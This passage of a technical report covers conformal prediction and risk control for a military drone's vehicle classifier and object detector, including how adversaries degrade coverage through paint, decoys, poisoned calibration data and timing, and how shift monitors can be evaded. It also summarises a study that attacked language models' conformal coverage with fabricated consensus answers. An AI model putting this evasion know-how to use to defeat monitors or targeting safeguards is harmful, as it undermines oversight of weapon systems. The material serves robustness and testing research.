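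Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested how set sizes change for unknown classes by showing their CIFAR-100 network photographs of places. At a 90% target, the average RAPS set grew only from 3.13 labels for familiar images to 3.70 for the places, so set size was a weak sign that an image was unfamiliar. With the energy adjustment, it grew to 5.53. Under APS, the average for places was 6.18 without the adjustment and 86.76 with it, out of 100 possible labels. RAPS sets probably stayed smaller because the RAPS penalty discourages large sets even when they are appropriate. An unfamiliar truck would again be a harder test than images so different from the training classes.

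The developer can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar vehicles, based on energy or on distance from the training data. Setting its threshold at the 476th smallest calibration value limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar vehicles, by the same argument about ranks. This does not determine how many buses the alarm catches, so the tester has to measure that with real buses. If the system outputs an alarm instead of a prediction set, up to 5% of familiar vehicles can trigger false alarms and up to another 5% can get sets that omit the true label. To keep 95% coverage overall, the developer has to divide the 5% between the two thresholds, for example 1% for the alarm and 4% for the sets.

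## Controlling errors of object detectors

The drone's classifier works on an image of a single vehicle, but a camera frame may show five vehicles or none, so an object detector has to find them first. It turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a confidence score for containing an object, and a score for every class.

A detector can miss a vehicle, misplace its box, give it the wrong label or mistake a bush for a vehicle. The number of detections varies between frames and often differs from the number of vehicles. Split conformal prediction deals with one yes-or-no event per image, whether the prediction set contains the true label. But a frame in which the detector finds four of five vehicles is only a partial success. Conformal risk control therefore limits a loss, a number that measures how much went wrong in the frame.

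### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, such as the number of pixels added around each box.
2. Choose a loss between 0 and a maximum B that never rises as λ rises, such as the share of a frame's vehicles that lie partly outside their boxes.
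3. For each value of λ, compute the average loss R(λ) on the n calibration images.
4. Use the smallest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image is at most α. With 200 images, a loss between 0 and 1 and a 10% limit, the rule becomes

R(λ) ≤ (201 × 0.1 − 1) / 200 = 0.0955.

The calibration loss must not exceed 9.55%. If it averages 9.8% with a margin of five pixels and 9.4% with six, the developer has to use six.

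The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who already knows the new image's loss and picks the smallest setting that keeps the average loss over all 201 images at or below 10%. The new image is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss at that setting is at most 10%. The real developer doesn't know the new loss and assumes the worst, a loss of 1. The resulting setting is at least as cautious, so the loss cannot be higher.

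Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. With 500 images and a 5% limit, the rule allows 24 misses, which again puts the threshold at the 476th score.

As with coverage, the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to calibrate software to miss, on average, at most 10% of a polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits.

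The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Otherwise, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the developer chose. A developer can repair a loss that breaks this rule by replacing its value at each setting with the highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a less conservative one, which adjusts only the average loss and guarantees the limit only as the number of calibration images approaches infinity.

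### Cut-off, margin and label set

A detector has three settings to calibrate, one for each way of getting a vehicle wrong.

| Setting | More cautious choice | Loss for one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cut-off | Lower, so more boxes remain | Share of vehicles missed |
| Box margin | Wider | Share of vehicles not fully inside their box |
| Label threshold | More labels per box | Share of vehicles whose label is not in their box's set |

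The confidence cut-off is set first because it determines which boxes are kept. Suppose a frame shows four vehicles, and the detector's boxes for them have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 removes two of the four boxes, for a loss of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 removes one, for a loss of 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.1 removes none, for a loss of zero.

The margin corrects misplaced boxes. Suppose the detector draws a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, but the vehicle extends 3 pixels beyond it on the left, 6 on the right and 1 at the bottom. A fixed margin of 6 pixels on every side would contain the vehicle, and so would a proportional margin of 15% of the box's width and height. The fixed margin more than doubles the area of this box, from 800 to 1,664 square pixels, but would hardly change a box 400 pixels wide. Developers therefore often prefer proportional margins when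 vehicles appear at very different sizes.

A developer can also calibrate the four sides of a box separately. The simplest way to keep the total error at 10% is to allow 2.5% per side, but this tends to make boxes larger than necessary. Calibrating the largest of the four gaps avoids the need to split the error between sides.

The label threshold works as in ordinary classification, except that each box gets its own prediction set.

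### Matching boxes to vehicles

Before computing these losses, the developer must decide which box belongs to which vehicle. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The IoU of the example box and its vehicle is about 0.78. Many studies keep only pairs above a minimum IoU, which removes missed objects from the calibration data, so the resulting guarantee applies only to objects that the detector finds.

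*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), an early study of railway signals, shows how much this matters. It used 3,414 frames from 41 videos of French railway lines and calibrated margins for a 10% limit. The table gives the average growth in a box's side length, computed as the square root of the growth in area. Average precision summarises a detector's accuracy across all cut-offs.

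| Detector | Average precision | Growth, detected signals only | Growth, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| DiffusionDet, not fine-tuned | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted, because it returned few but precise boxes. When missed signals also counted, its boxes had to grow to 13 times their original length and height, which made them too large to locate a signal.

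Without fine-tuning, YOLOv5m and DETR could not meet the 10% limit, however large the margin added to their boxes. At the study's fixed cut-off of 0.3, they returned no box to enlarge on too many images. A guarantee that includes missed vehicles therefore requires calibrating the cut-off as well as the margin.

### Sequential risk control

Calibrating the cut-off and then the margin on the same 200 images breaks exchangeability for the margin. The cut-off determines which boxes remain, and therefore how wide the margin must be, but it depends on those 200 images and not on the new image.

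*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) solves this by computing two cut-offs. The first assumes the worst possible loss on the new image, and the drone uses it in flight. The second assumes zero loss, so it is slightly higher and keeps fewer boxes. The developer uses it only to calibrate the margin and the label threshold. If the developer knew the new image's loss, they would choose a cut-off between these two, so calibrating with the higher one makes the margin and label sets, if anything, larger than needed.

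With 200 images, a 2% limit for the cut-off and 5% each for margins and labels, the calculation runs as follows:

- The cut-off for flight must keep the average calibration loss at or below 1.51%.
- The cut-off for calibrating the other settings must keep it at or below 2.01%.
- With the boxes that remain at the second cut-off, the margin and the label threshold must each keep their average loss at or below about 4.5%.

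The cut-off step uses the largest of three average losses: its own, the margin loss at the widest allowed margin, and the label loss with every class listed. This ensures that the later steps can meet their limits.

The budget is the sum of the limits. The larger of the margin loss and the label loss in each frame has an expected value of at most 5% + 5% = 10%. Including the cut-off's loss raises the total to 12%. The developer can give a larger share of the budget to the harder or less important task, but must fix the split before seeing the calibration results.

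The method matches every true object to its nearest remaining box, so a missed object still counts toward the loss. But lowering the cut-off can add a box that becomes the nearest match and fits worse than the old one, which raises the loss. The researchers apply the worst-case repair here too, which makes the margins and label sets larger.

What "nearest" means turned out to be decisive. They calibrated DETR on 2,500 photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 object classes, and tested it on another 2,500. These are the best results for each matching rule at a total limit of 10%:

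| Matching rule | Growth in side length | Labels per box |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest score for the true label | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of margin and label score | 1.40 | 8.7 |

A rule that matches objects to predicted boxes by position alone may pair a truck with a well-placed box that has the wrong label, so the label set has to grow until it includes the right one. Matching by label alone may pair the truck with a box around another truck across the frame. Combining position and label is a compromise, but nearly nine labels per box would be useless for a drone with six classes.

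Measured losses stayed at or very close to their limits throughout the benchmark, but output size varied greatly. Many combinations of losses and matching rules produced boxes as large as the image or sets with dozens of labels. The table reports the best of many runs, so a developer should choose the combination on separate images and expect somewhat worse results on new ones.

The choice of loss also involves a trade-off between box size and coverage. Requiring boxes to contain whole objects took an average growth of 1.58, while limiting the uncovered share of each object's area took only 1.06. The looser loss may be enough to point a camera at a vehicle, but it is riskier if a classifier must then identify the vehicle from the cropped image, because the crop could leave out the gun.

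### Margins that depend on the label or the image

A developer can also calibrate labels first, then use them to choose margins. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) build a label set with 99% coverage in each class, then apply the largest margin that any label in the set requires. If military trucks need a margin of 6 pixels and ambulances need 9, a box labelled "military truck or ambulance" gets 9, which is wide enough even if the top label is wrong.

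The tests used COCO and two collections of street scenes. A separate comparison on COCO evaluated box intervals that were meant to contain the true box 90% of the time. Intervals from five separately trained detectors contained it 21% of the time and were 12 pixels wide on average. Conformal intervals contained it 88% of the time but were 55 pixels wide on average. These results exclude objects that the detectors missed.

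Timans and colleagues multiply the two coverage levels, 0.99 × 0.90, to get a joint guarantee of 89.1%. This assumes that label errors and box errors are independent. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, point out that distance and partial cover make both errors more likely at the same time. The product is still a valid lower limit if correct labels and correct boxes tend to occur together. Adding the error rates instead, 1% + 10%, gives a guarantee of 89% without assuming anything about how the errors are related, and this is only 0.1 percentage points lower.

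Fixed margins in the two-step study covered large objects too rarely. Scaling each margin by the disagreement among several detectors gave more even coverage, but the drone would have to run all of them. Ries and colleagues get the scale from a single pass by training the detector to predict the variance of each coordinate. On KITTI, a driving dataset, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the 60% guaranteed at their error level.

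The same approach also gave tighter boxes on scenes from a collection not used in training. However, the researchers split each collection into calibration and test images, so the shift was between training and calibration. The result supports recalibrating an existing detector for a new place, but does not show that the old margins remain valid there.

### Runways and other aerial images

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025), by Airbus researchers and partners, studies a task closer to the drone's, which is detecting runways from approaching aircraft. The researchers trained two small detectors on synthetic images and tested them on real and synthetic ones. Other software then locates the runway's corners in the image cropped to the detector's box, so the box must contain the whole runway.

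Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, averages precision over recall levels and classes. It counts a box as correct if it overlaps the object enough. The study's conformal mAP also requires the box to contain the entire runway. YOLOv5 scored 96.9% on ordinary mAP but only 0.8% on conformal mAP. Enlarging the boxes by an average of about nine pixels per side raised the conformal score to 56.9% and lowered the ordinary one to 92.7%. A buyer who saw only the ordinary scores would choose the version without enlarged boxes, which almost always cuts off part of the runway.

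These margins allowed a 30% error rate, and the enlarged boxes contained the runway 74% to 77% of the time across the detectors and margin types. A landing system would need a much lower error rate and therefore wider margins. Each image contained exactly one runway, which avoids the problem of matching boxes to objects that arises on a road with several vehicles.

*TriCCOT* (2026), a design for detecting space objects on board, likewise widens boxes before a second network classifies their contents. It corrects each side separately, and the correction can move a side inward if the detector regularly places it too far out. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) applies split conformal prediction to the estimated position of a refuelling drogue instead of a box. Both methods would suit a drone that acts on position, but neither limits the number of objects the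 detector misses.

### What an average loss can hide

An average miss rate of 9.5% over 200 frames can mean that the detector misses about a tenth of the vehicles in every frame, or that it finds every vehicle in 181 frames and none in the other 19. If total failures matter most, the developer can set the loss to 1 whenever a frame contains any missed vehicle. The guarantee then applies to the share of frames with a miss, and a tester can check it by counting those frames.

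Empty frames lower the average loss further, because both the railway study and the sequential method assign a loss of zero to images without objects. If 150 of the drone's 200 calibration frames show an empty road, the 9.55% limit allows an average loss of 38% on the other 50. The developer should calibrate only on frames that contain vehicles.

Averaging over frames also gives each vehicle in a convoy less weight than a vehicle that appears alone. Suppose a detector finds the only vehicle in each of 100 frames, but misses two of ten in each of another 100. The average loss per frame is 10%, but the detector has missed 200 of 1,100 vehicles, or 18%. Whoever writes a requirement therefore has to specify whether its limit applies to the average loss per frame or to the share of all vehicles missed.

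An average can also hide failures on rare classes. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a paper on factory inspection, warns that a detector can miss every example of a rare defect and still meet its limit on average risk. Separate thresholds for rare defects give uninformative prediction sets, so the paper controls the average risk across groups and gives severe defects more weight. If the drone's six classes counted equally, missing every ambulance would produce an average loss of at least 16.7%, above a 10% limit. The detector could still miss 60% of ambulances and meet that limit if it found everything else.

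Errors in the calibration labels can also make the margins too large to be useful. COCO's annotators sometimes drew an extra box around a whole group of objects, and if the detector does not reproduce that box, calibration may require enormous margins to cover it. Before setting the final values, someone should check the frames with the highest losses against a labelling rule fixed in advance.

### False alarms

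With a lower confidence cut-off, a detector finds more vehicles but also keeps more false boxes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a benchmark for camera-based drone detection, reports both the false negative rate (the share of targets missed) and the false discovery rate (the share of boxes that are false).

Suppose a set of frames contains 100 vehicles. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds 80 and adds 10 false boxes. At 0.1, it finds 92 and adds 200 false boxes. The false negative rate falls from 20% to 8%, while the false discovery rate rises from 11% to 68%. At 0.1, an operator would have to reject about two of every three boxes.

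Risk control cannot easily limit the false discovery rate, because lowering the cut-off may admit true or false boxes and so move the rate either way. Andéol and colleagues report that the worst-case repair generally fails for this rate, since even the lowest repaired loss is too high. Their sequential method does not guarantee any limit on false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares several conformal detection studies and names only one, on lung nodules, that reports false positives at its guaranteed detection rate.

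The number of false boxes per frame is easier to handle, because raising the cut-off can only reduce it. The developer can use this number, capped at some maximum, as a loss to find the lowest acceptable cut-off. If limiting false boxes requires a cut-off of at least 0.4, but limiting misses requires one of at most 0.2, the drone needs a better detector.

A system that only alerts an operator can use a simpler measure of error. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls how often a camera fails to raise an alarm for an image that shows fire or smoke. The drone's equivalent would be an alert for any frame containing a vehicle. This approach needs no margins or label sets, but a frame with five trucks counts as a success even if the detector finds only one.

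### Frames from the same flight

As in acceptance tests, 200 video frames from one flight provide far less evidence than 200 independent examples, because they share the same weather, altitude and often the same vehicles. The railway researchers left at least five seconds between detections to avoid repeated images of the same signal. But their 3,414 images came from only 41 videos, so they provide much less evidence about a new railway line than the same number of independent images would.

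A safer method treats each flight as one calibration example and uses the average loss over its frames. The same formula then applies, with n as the number of flights:

| Flights | Highest average calibration loss for a 10% limit |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 8.2% |
| 200 | 9.55% |

Two hundred frames from ten flights would therefore allow an average loss of only 1%. The guarantee applies to the average loss on a new flight, provided that flight is exchangeable with the calibration flights. More frames per flight make the estimate of each flight's loss more precise but do not raise n.

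### Cost on the device

The calibrated detector stores a cut-off, a margin and a label threshold. For each box that passes the cut-off, it adjusts four coordinates and compares six class scores with the label threshold. Even the 26 boxes that DETR kept on average in the strictest COCO test would need only about 260 simple operations. Andéol and colleagues call this computation negligible compared with a forward pass.

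Processing the extra boxes can take much longer. If the drone crops each box and runs its 6 ms classifier on each crop, 26 boxes take 156 ms. If the detector also takes 6 ms, only two crops fit within the 20 ms limit. A detector that outputs class scores for every box avoids these extra passes. Otherwise, the developer has to measure the time per frame at the calibrated cut-off, including the frames with the most boxes.

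## How an adapting enemy breaks the coverage guarantee

The proof of 95% coverage uses exchangeability in only one step, to show that the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The rest of the proof, as Angelopoulos and colleagues present it, is arithmetic that holds for any numbers. Exchangeability depends on how the images were produced, which an enemy can change.

Suppose the drone's developer calibrates in May. In June, the enemy notices that trucks under nets tend to survive and puts nets on all its trucks. A truck photographed in June is no longer exchangeable with the 500 calibration examples, because the enemy chose its appearance after learning which trucks the drone misses. If half of the netted trucks score above the threshold, the prediction sets omit the true label for those trucks, even though the drone hasn't changed. The enemy can do this just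 by watching which vehicles get hit, without knowing the threshold or the network.

### Drift and response

Ordinary drift, such as snowfall or an army buying new trucks, can be severe, but it would happen even if the drone never flew. Other changes are responses to what the drone recognises, so improving the drone may provoke new ones.

| Change | Military example | Effect on scores | Usual cause |
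|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, through weather | Snow covers vehicles | True labels often score higher as details disappear | Drift |
| Appearance, through camouflage | Striped paint on trucks | True labels score higher if the paint hides features the network uses | Response |
| Mix of classes | More ambulances during an offensive | Unchanged within each class, but the overall distribution shifts | Drift, or a response if the enemy favours vehicles the drone misses |
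| Decoys | An inflatable tank | "Tank" scores well but is now wrong | Response |
| New vehicle types | A newly built self-propelled gun | Often higher for the true label, which has no score if its class is missing | Mostly drift |
| Small deliberate perturbations | Radar reflectors placed to mislead a classifier | True labels score above the threshold by design | Response |
| Corrupted calibration data | Mislabelled photographs planted online | The threshold itself moves | Response |
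| Chosen moments | Convoys that move only in fog | Each image looks familiar, but high scores become more common | Response |

An enemy can lower coverage without paint or equipment by choosing when to move. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show fog, and coverage is 70% in fog and 97.8% otherwise, which gives 95% overall. If the enemy moves only in fog, coverage falls to 70%. A separate threshold for fog would restore 95% coverage there, provided that the new fog images are exchangeable with the old ones. The enemy could then look for another condition with low coverage, such as dusk or a particular viewing angle.

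Decoys are harder to deal with because something that looks like a tank may no longer be one. If an inflatable tank looks exactly like a real one to the camera, no score computed from the image can distinguish them. Without a decoy class, every decoy counts as a miss. With a decoy class and new calibration images, the drone could correctly report "tank or decoy", but that would not help anyone decide whether to fire.

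An enemy who corrupts calibration data can do more damage by making the drone too cautious than by making it too confident. Suppose the threshold is the 476th smallest of 500 calibration scores. If the enemy plants 100 very easy images among the 500, the threshold becomes the 376th smallest of the 400 genuine scores, and average coverage falls only to 93.8%. But if just 25 images carry absurd labels that give them scores close to 1, the threshold is also close to 1, and the drone lists almost every class for every vehicle.

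An enemy can also corrupt the calibration data by hiding vehicles from the flights that collect the images. If it hides the tenth of its vehicles that are hardest to recognise, and all of these score above the resulting threshold, coverage is 95% for the other nine tenths and zero for the hidden tenth, or 85.5% overall.

### A bound on the lost coverage

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove how much coverage can be lost when exchangeability fails:

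coverage ≥ 1 − α − [Σ wᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ)] / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new example and calibration example i swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The developer fixes the weights wᵢ in advance, each between 0 and 1. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets them all to 1, so the lost coverage is at most about the average of the 500 distances. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds.

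For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that each swap distance is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of the calibration example and the new example. Suppose the enemy changes its behavior in 30% of encounters and not in the rest. Then t is at most 0.3, each swap distance is at most 0.51, and the bound guarantees only about 44% coverage.

A simpler argument gives a better limit when all the calibration images come from one source. The threshold is already fixed when the new image arrives, so changing that image's distribution by t can reduce coverage by at most t, which guarantees at least 65% coverage.

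The bound also holds when the distances are measured between scores instead of whole images, which can make it much tighter. If the enemy paints a new badge on every truck, old and new images are easy to tell apart, so the distance between them may be close to 1. But if the network ignores the badge, the scores keep the same distribution and no coverage is lost.

Nobody can compute the bound for an enemy's next move, because the bound depends on the distribution of an image that the enemy has not yet produced. Suppose the developer photographs hundreds of repainted trucks, confirms their true labels and estimates a distance of 0.1. That estimate applies only to the paint in those photographs. If the enemy may choose anything, the distance could be 1, and the bound then allows coverage of zero. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage for a case unlike the training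 data without further assumptions. A usable guarantee must assume some limit on the enemy, such as the cap on the size of each change that certified protection uses.

### When the enemy adapts 30% of encounters

If the enemy adapts a share p of encounters, and the prediction sets cover a share a of those, then

total coverage = (1 − p) × 95% + p × a.

If 30% of vehicles have adapted (p) and 40% of those are covered (a), total coverage is 78.5%, with 66.5% from the vehicles that haven't adapted and 12% from those that have. If none of the adapted vehicles are covered, total coverage is 66.5%.

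| Share of encounters adapted | None of those covered | 40% covered | 70% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 78.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |

A tester can estimate *a* by giving a team of soldiers paint, nets and a week with the drone, then counting how often the prediction sets include the true labels of the vehicles they prepared. The result applies to that team and that week, and an enemy with more time might lower coverage further. The share *p* depends on the war, so no acceptance test can measure it. A buyer should ask for total coverage over a range of values of *p*.

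The drone may give no warning that coverage has fallen. The truck image in the earlier examples had the prediction set "military truck or civilian truck". Suppose new paint moves its three highest scores to different labels, giving 76% for civilian truck, 17% for ambulance and 4% for military truck. The set is now "civilian truck or ambulance", which leaves out military truck. It still has two labels, and the top score and entropy are unchanged. If all adapted images change in this way, average set size stays constant while coverage falls.

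Paint can also make the network spread its probabilities over many classes. The prediction sets then grow and the drone abstains more often, so the operator can see that something has changed. The abstentions still help the enemy if its aim is to keep trucks from being attacked.

### Measured losses

Coverage can fall well below its target even when nobody is trying to reduce it. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the true values. When they shuffled the same data, coverage was 89.9%, so the order of the data accounts for nearly all of the loss. In a second test, they used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in votes elsewhere, and coverage was 74.3%. Both tests used numerical intervals, but the same coverage argument applies to labels.

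An attack can concentrate the loss of coverage. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions, then showed them invented answers, attributed to other models, that all chose the same wrong option. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, 19.8% of correct answers dropped out of the prediction sets and 3.2% entered them, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

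An attacker who chose which questions to target did much more damage with each attack. Hu and Su let attackers who did not know the correct answers target 10% of the questions.

| How the attacker chose questions | Coverage lost on those questions |
|---|---|
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | 40.2 points |
| Largest prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Lowest confidence of a separate model | 36.4 points |
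| At random | 14.3 points |

Choosing by the system's reported confidence lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so a monitor that tracked the average would have shown little change. Choosing with the separate model worked almost as well, which suggests that an enemy could find a drone's weak points with a classifier of its own, without access to the drone.

When every question was attacked, the share of sets containing a single answer fell from 44.6% to 9.2%, which gave some warning. If the attack had affected a random tenth of the questions, the share would have fallen only to about 41%. When the attack changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only that wrong answer about 12% of the time, and 71% of the time for the largest model tested. A drone that acts on single-label sets would sometimes act on a wrong label, although the experiment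 does not show how often.

### Decoys, paint and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test of a person detector built for DARPA. According to Business Insider, the developers trained it with a team of Marines for six days. Eight Marines then tried to reach the detector, in the middle of a traffic circle, without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* (Inquirer Technology) reports that the detector noticed none of them. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that the Marines found these tricks in a day.

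All three articles retell the same anecdote, and eight people are too few to establish an error rate. But the test does show that recording the right people is not enough. The developers had worked with this same team, but the Marines knew what the detector recognised and changed their behaviour.

Russian forces have tried similar ideas in the war against Ukraine. They began covering bombers with old tyres around August 2023. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) quotes Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's first chief technology officer, as saying many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The article also shows Russian trucks in at least two high-contrast paint patterns, one striped and one leaf-like.

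Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), expects any one camouflage pattern to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the enemy could then change the paint and start the cycle again.

How well the paint works is unknown. Newdick notes that infrared sensors may be less affected, that the patterns are conspicuous to people, and that a drone could be trained to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An analyst quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and any thermal camouflage. This limits the enemy, because paint that defeats one camera may make a truck easier to find with another.

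Recent reports also describe several kinds of decoy:

- Martelli (2026), in *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina*, relays a Telegraph report that Russia is buying inflatable tanks and aircraft from Chinese sellers. A copy of an aircraft reportedly costs a few hundred dollars.
- Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons left in plain view near well-hidden real ones.
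- UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) reports false firing positions staffed by mannequins, meant to distract drones with machine vision.
- In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes unarmed Russian drones with a lens that makes them look like armed ones on radar. Media reports put them at half of the drones in some attacks.

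In a hypothetical equal mix of armed drones and decoys, a classifier that covered 95% of the armed drones but treated every decoy as armed would have only 47.5% coverage overall. Maurin, who runs a company that develops decoys, says the effect on automated classifiers is a proposal rather than an observed result, and expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy. These reports are good evidence that armies adapt to being watched, and in some cases specifically to machine vision, but none measures how much coverage a military classifier loses.

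### Detecting a shift by betting

A developer can monitor a fielded drone for signs that exchangeability has failed. Since true labels are rarely available, the monitor usually tracks a number computed from the image alone, such as the entropy of the softmax scores. For each new image, it computes r, the share of comparison images whose entropy is no higher than the new image's. Without a shift, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

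A conformal test martingale turns these ranks into a running bet. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each image, chooses a stake η between −2 and 2. It then multiplies its money by

1 + η(r − 0.5).

With a stake of 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm goes off when the money reaches 20 units. Without a shift, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Nine ranks of 0.9 in a row would trigger the alarm, because 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. The monitor should use one frame per encounter, as in acceptance testing, because consecutive frames of one unusual truck can produce such a streak.

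The standard version of the monitor compares each image with all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the shift, so the new conditions gradually come to look normal. If the shift was there from the first image, the monitor has no images from before it to use for comparison. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran such monitors 50 times on a change in the mix of classes that cut accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of the monitors detected the shift, even when it came after a period of normal data. The paper also shows that these monitors do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

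Newer versions instead compare each image with a fixed reference set. They subtract a penalty from each bet because a finite reference set only approximates normal conditions. In one simulation in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), an earlier monitor of this kind took a median of 24 observations to detect a shift that came immediately, but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal observations. The monitor's betting total had fallen during the normal period and had to recover first.

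Their own method divides its starting money among bettors who begin at different times, so some of it has not yet been bet when the shift comes. In a test with 1,000 reference photographs, the latest shift to heavily corrupted images came after 8,000 clean ones. For that shift, the new method's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth in delay is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

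Even the shorter delay may be too long in combat. If coverage fell to 40%, the prediction sets would omit the true label for about 31 of those 51 vehicles before the alarm. The method's time and memory requirements also grow roughly with the square of the number of images, so it would suit a computer at the base better than the drone's small module.

### Staying below the alarm

The penalty that prevents false alarms also hides small shifts. A common formula for it is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of reference images and δ is the accepted chance that the reference set is misleading. With 500 images and δ = 5%, the penalty is about 0.061. If adapted vehicles have an average rank of 0.7 instead of 0.5 and make up 30% of encounters, the overall average rises to 0.56. This shift of 0.06 is smaller than the penalty, so no constant stake has a positive expected profit, however many vehicles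 are checked. With 5,000 reference images, the penalty falls to 0.019 and the shift becomes detectable, though slowly.

An enemy can also keep the average rank at 0.5 by making some vehicles look unusually clear and others unusually blurred. This monitor bets only on whether ranks are high or low on average, so it would miss the change. *WATCH*, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), mentions earlier work that runs several martingales on different features of the data, which makes such a change harder to hide.

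A change in what an appearance means may be undetectable from the images alone. Swapping the repainted truck's scores between classes leaves the entropy unchanged, and a perfect decoy looks like the tank it imitates. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses scores that depend on the label to detect such changes. To label the drone's images, someone would have to identify the vehicles afterwards, for example by inspecting wreckage. This takes time and covers only vehicles that were attacked and could later be examined.

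The enemy can also evade the monitor by acting quickly. A convoy of 20 repainted trucks can pass before the monitor has enough observations to detect the change, and the enemy can then go back to the old paint.

The enemy may want to trigger the alarm. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only while conditions stay the same, so harmless changes, such as mud on every vehicle, can set the alarm off repeatedly. The operators then have to ground the drone each time or start ignoring the alarm.

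## Updating the threshold in the field

An alarm can show that conditions have changed, but it does not supply a new threshold. To get one, the developer can reweight the old calibration images to resemble the new conditions, move the threshold after each confirmed hit or miss, or label some new images and calibrate again. The choice depends on what the developer can learn about the new vehicles and on how fast the enemy reacts.

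### Reweighting old calibration images

Suppose 50 of the drone's 500 calibration images show fog, but 40% of the vehicles it now meets are in fog. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives each calibration image x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x under the new conditions) / (probability of x under the old ones)

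Each fog image gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each clear image gets 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. The new image also gets a weight, and its unknown score is treated as infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration images with scores at or below it carry at least 95% of the total weight. With equal weights, the threshold is again the 476th score.

Estimating the weights requires many new images, but they don't need labels. The developer can train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and convert its probabilities into the weights.

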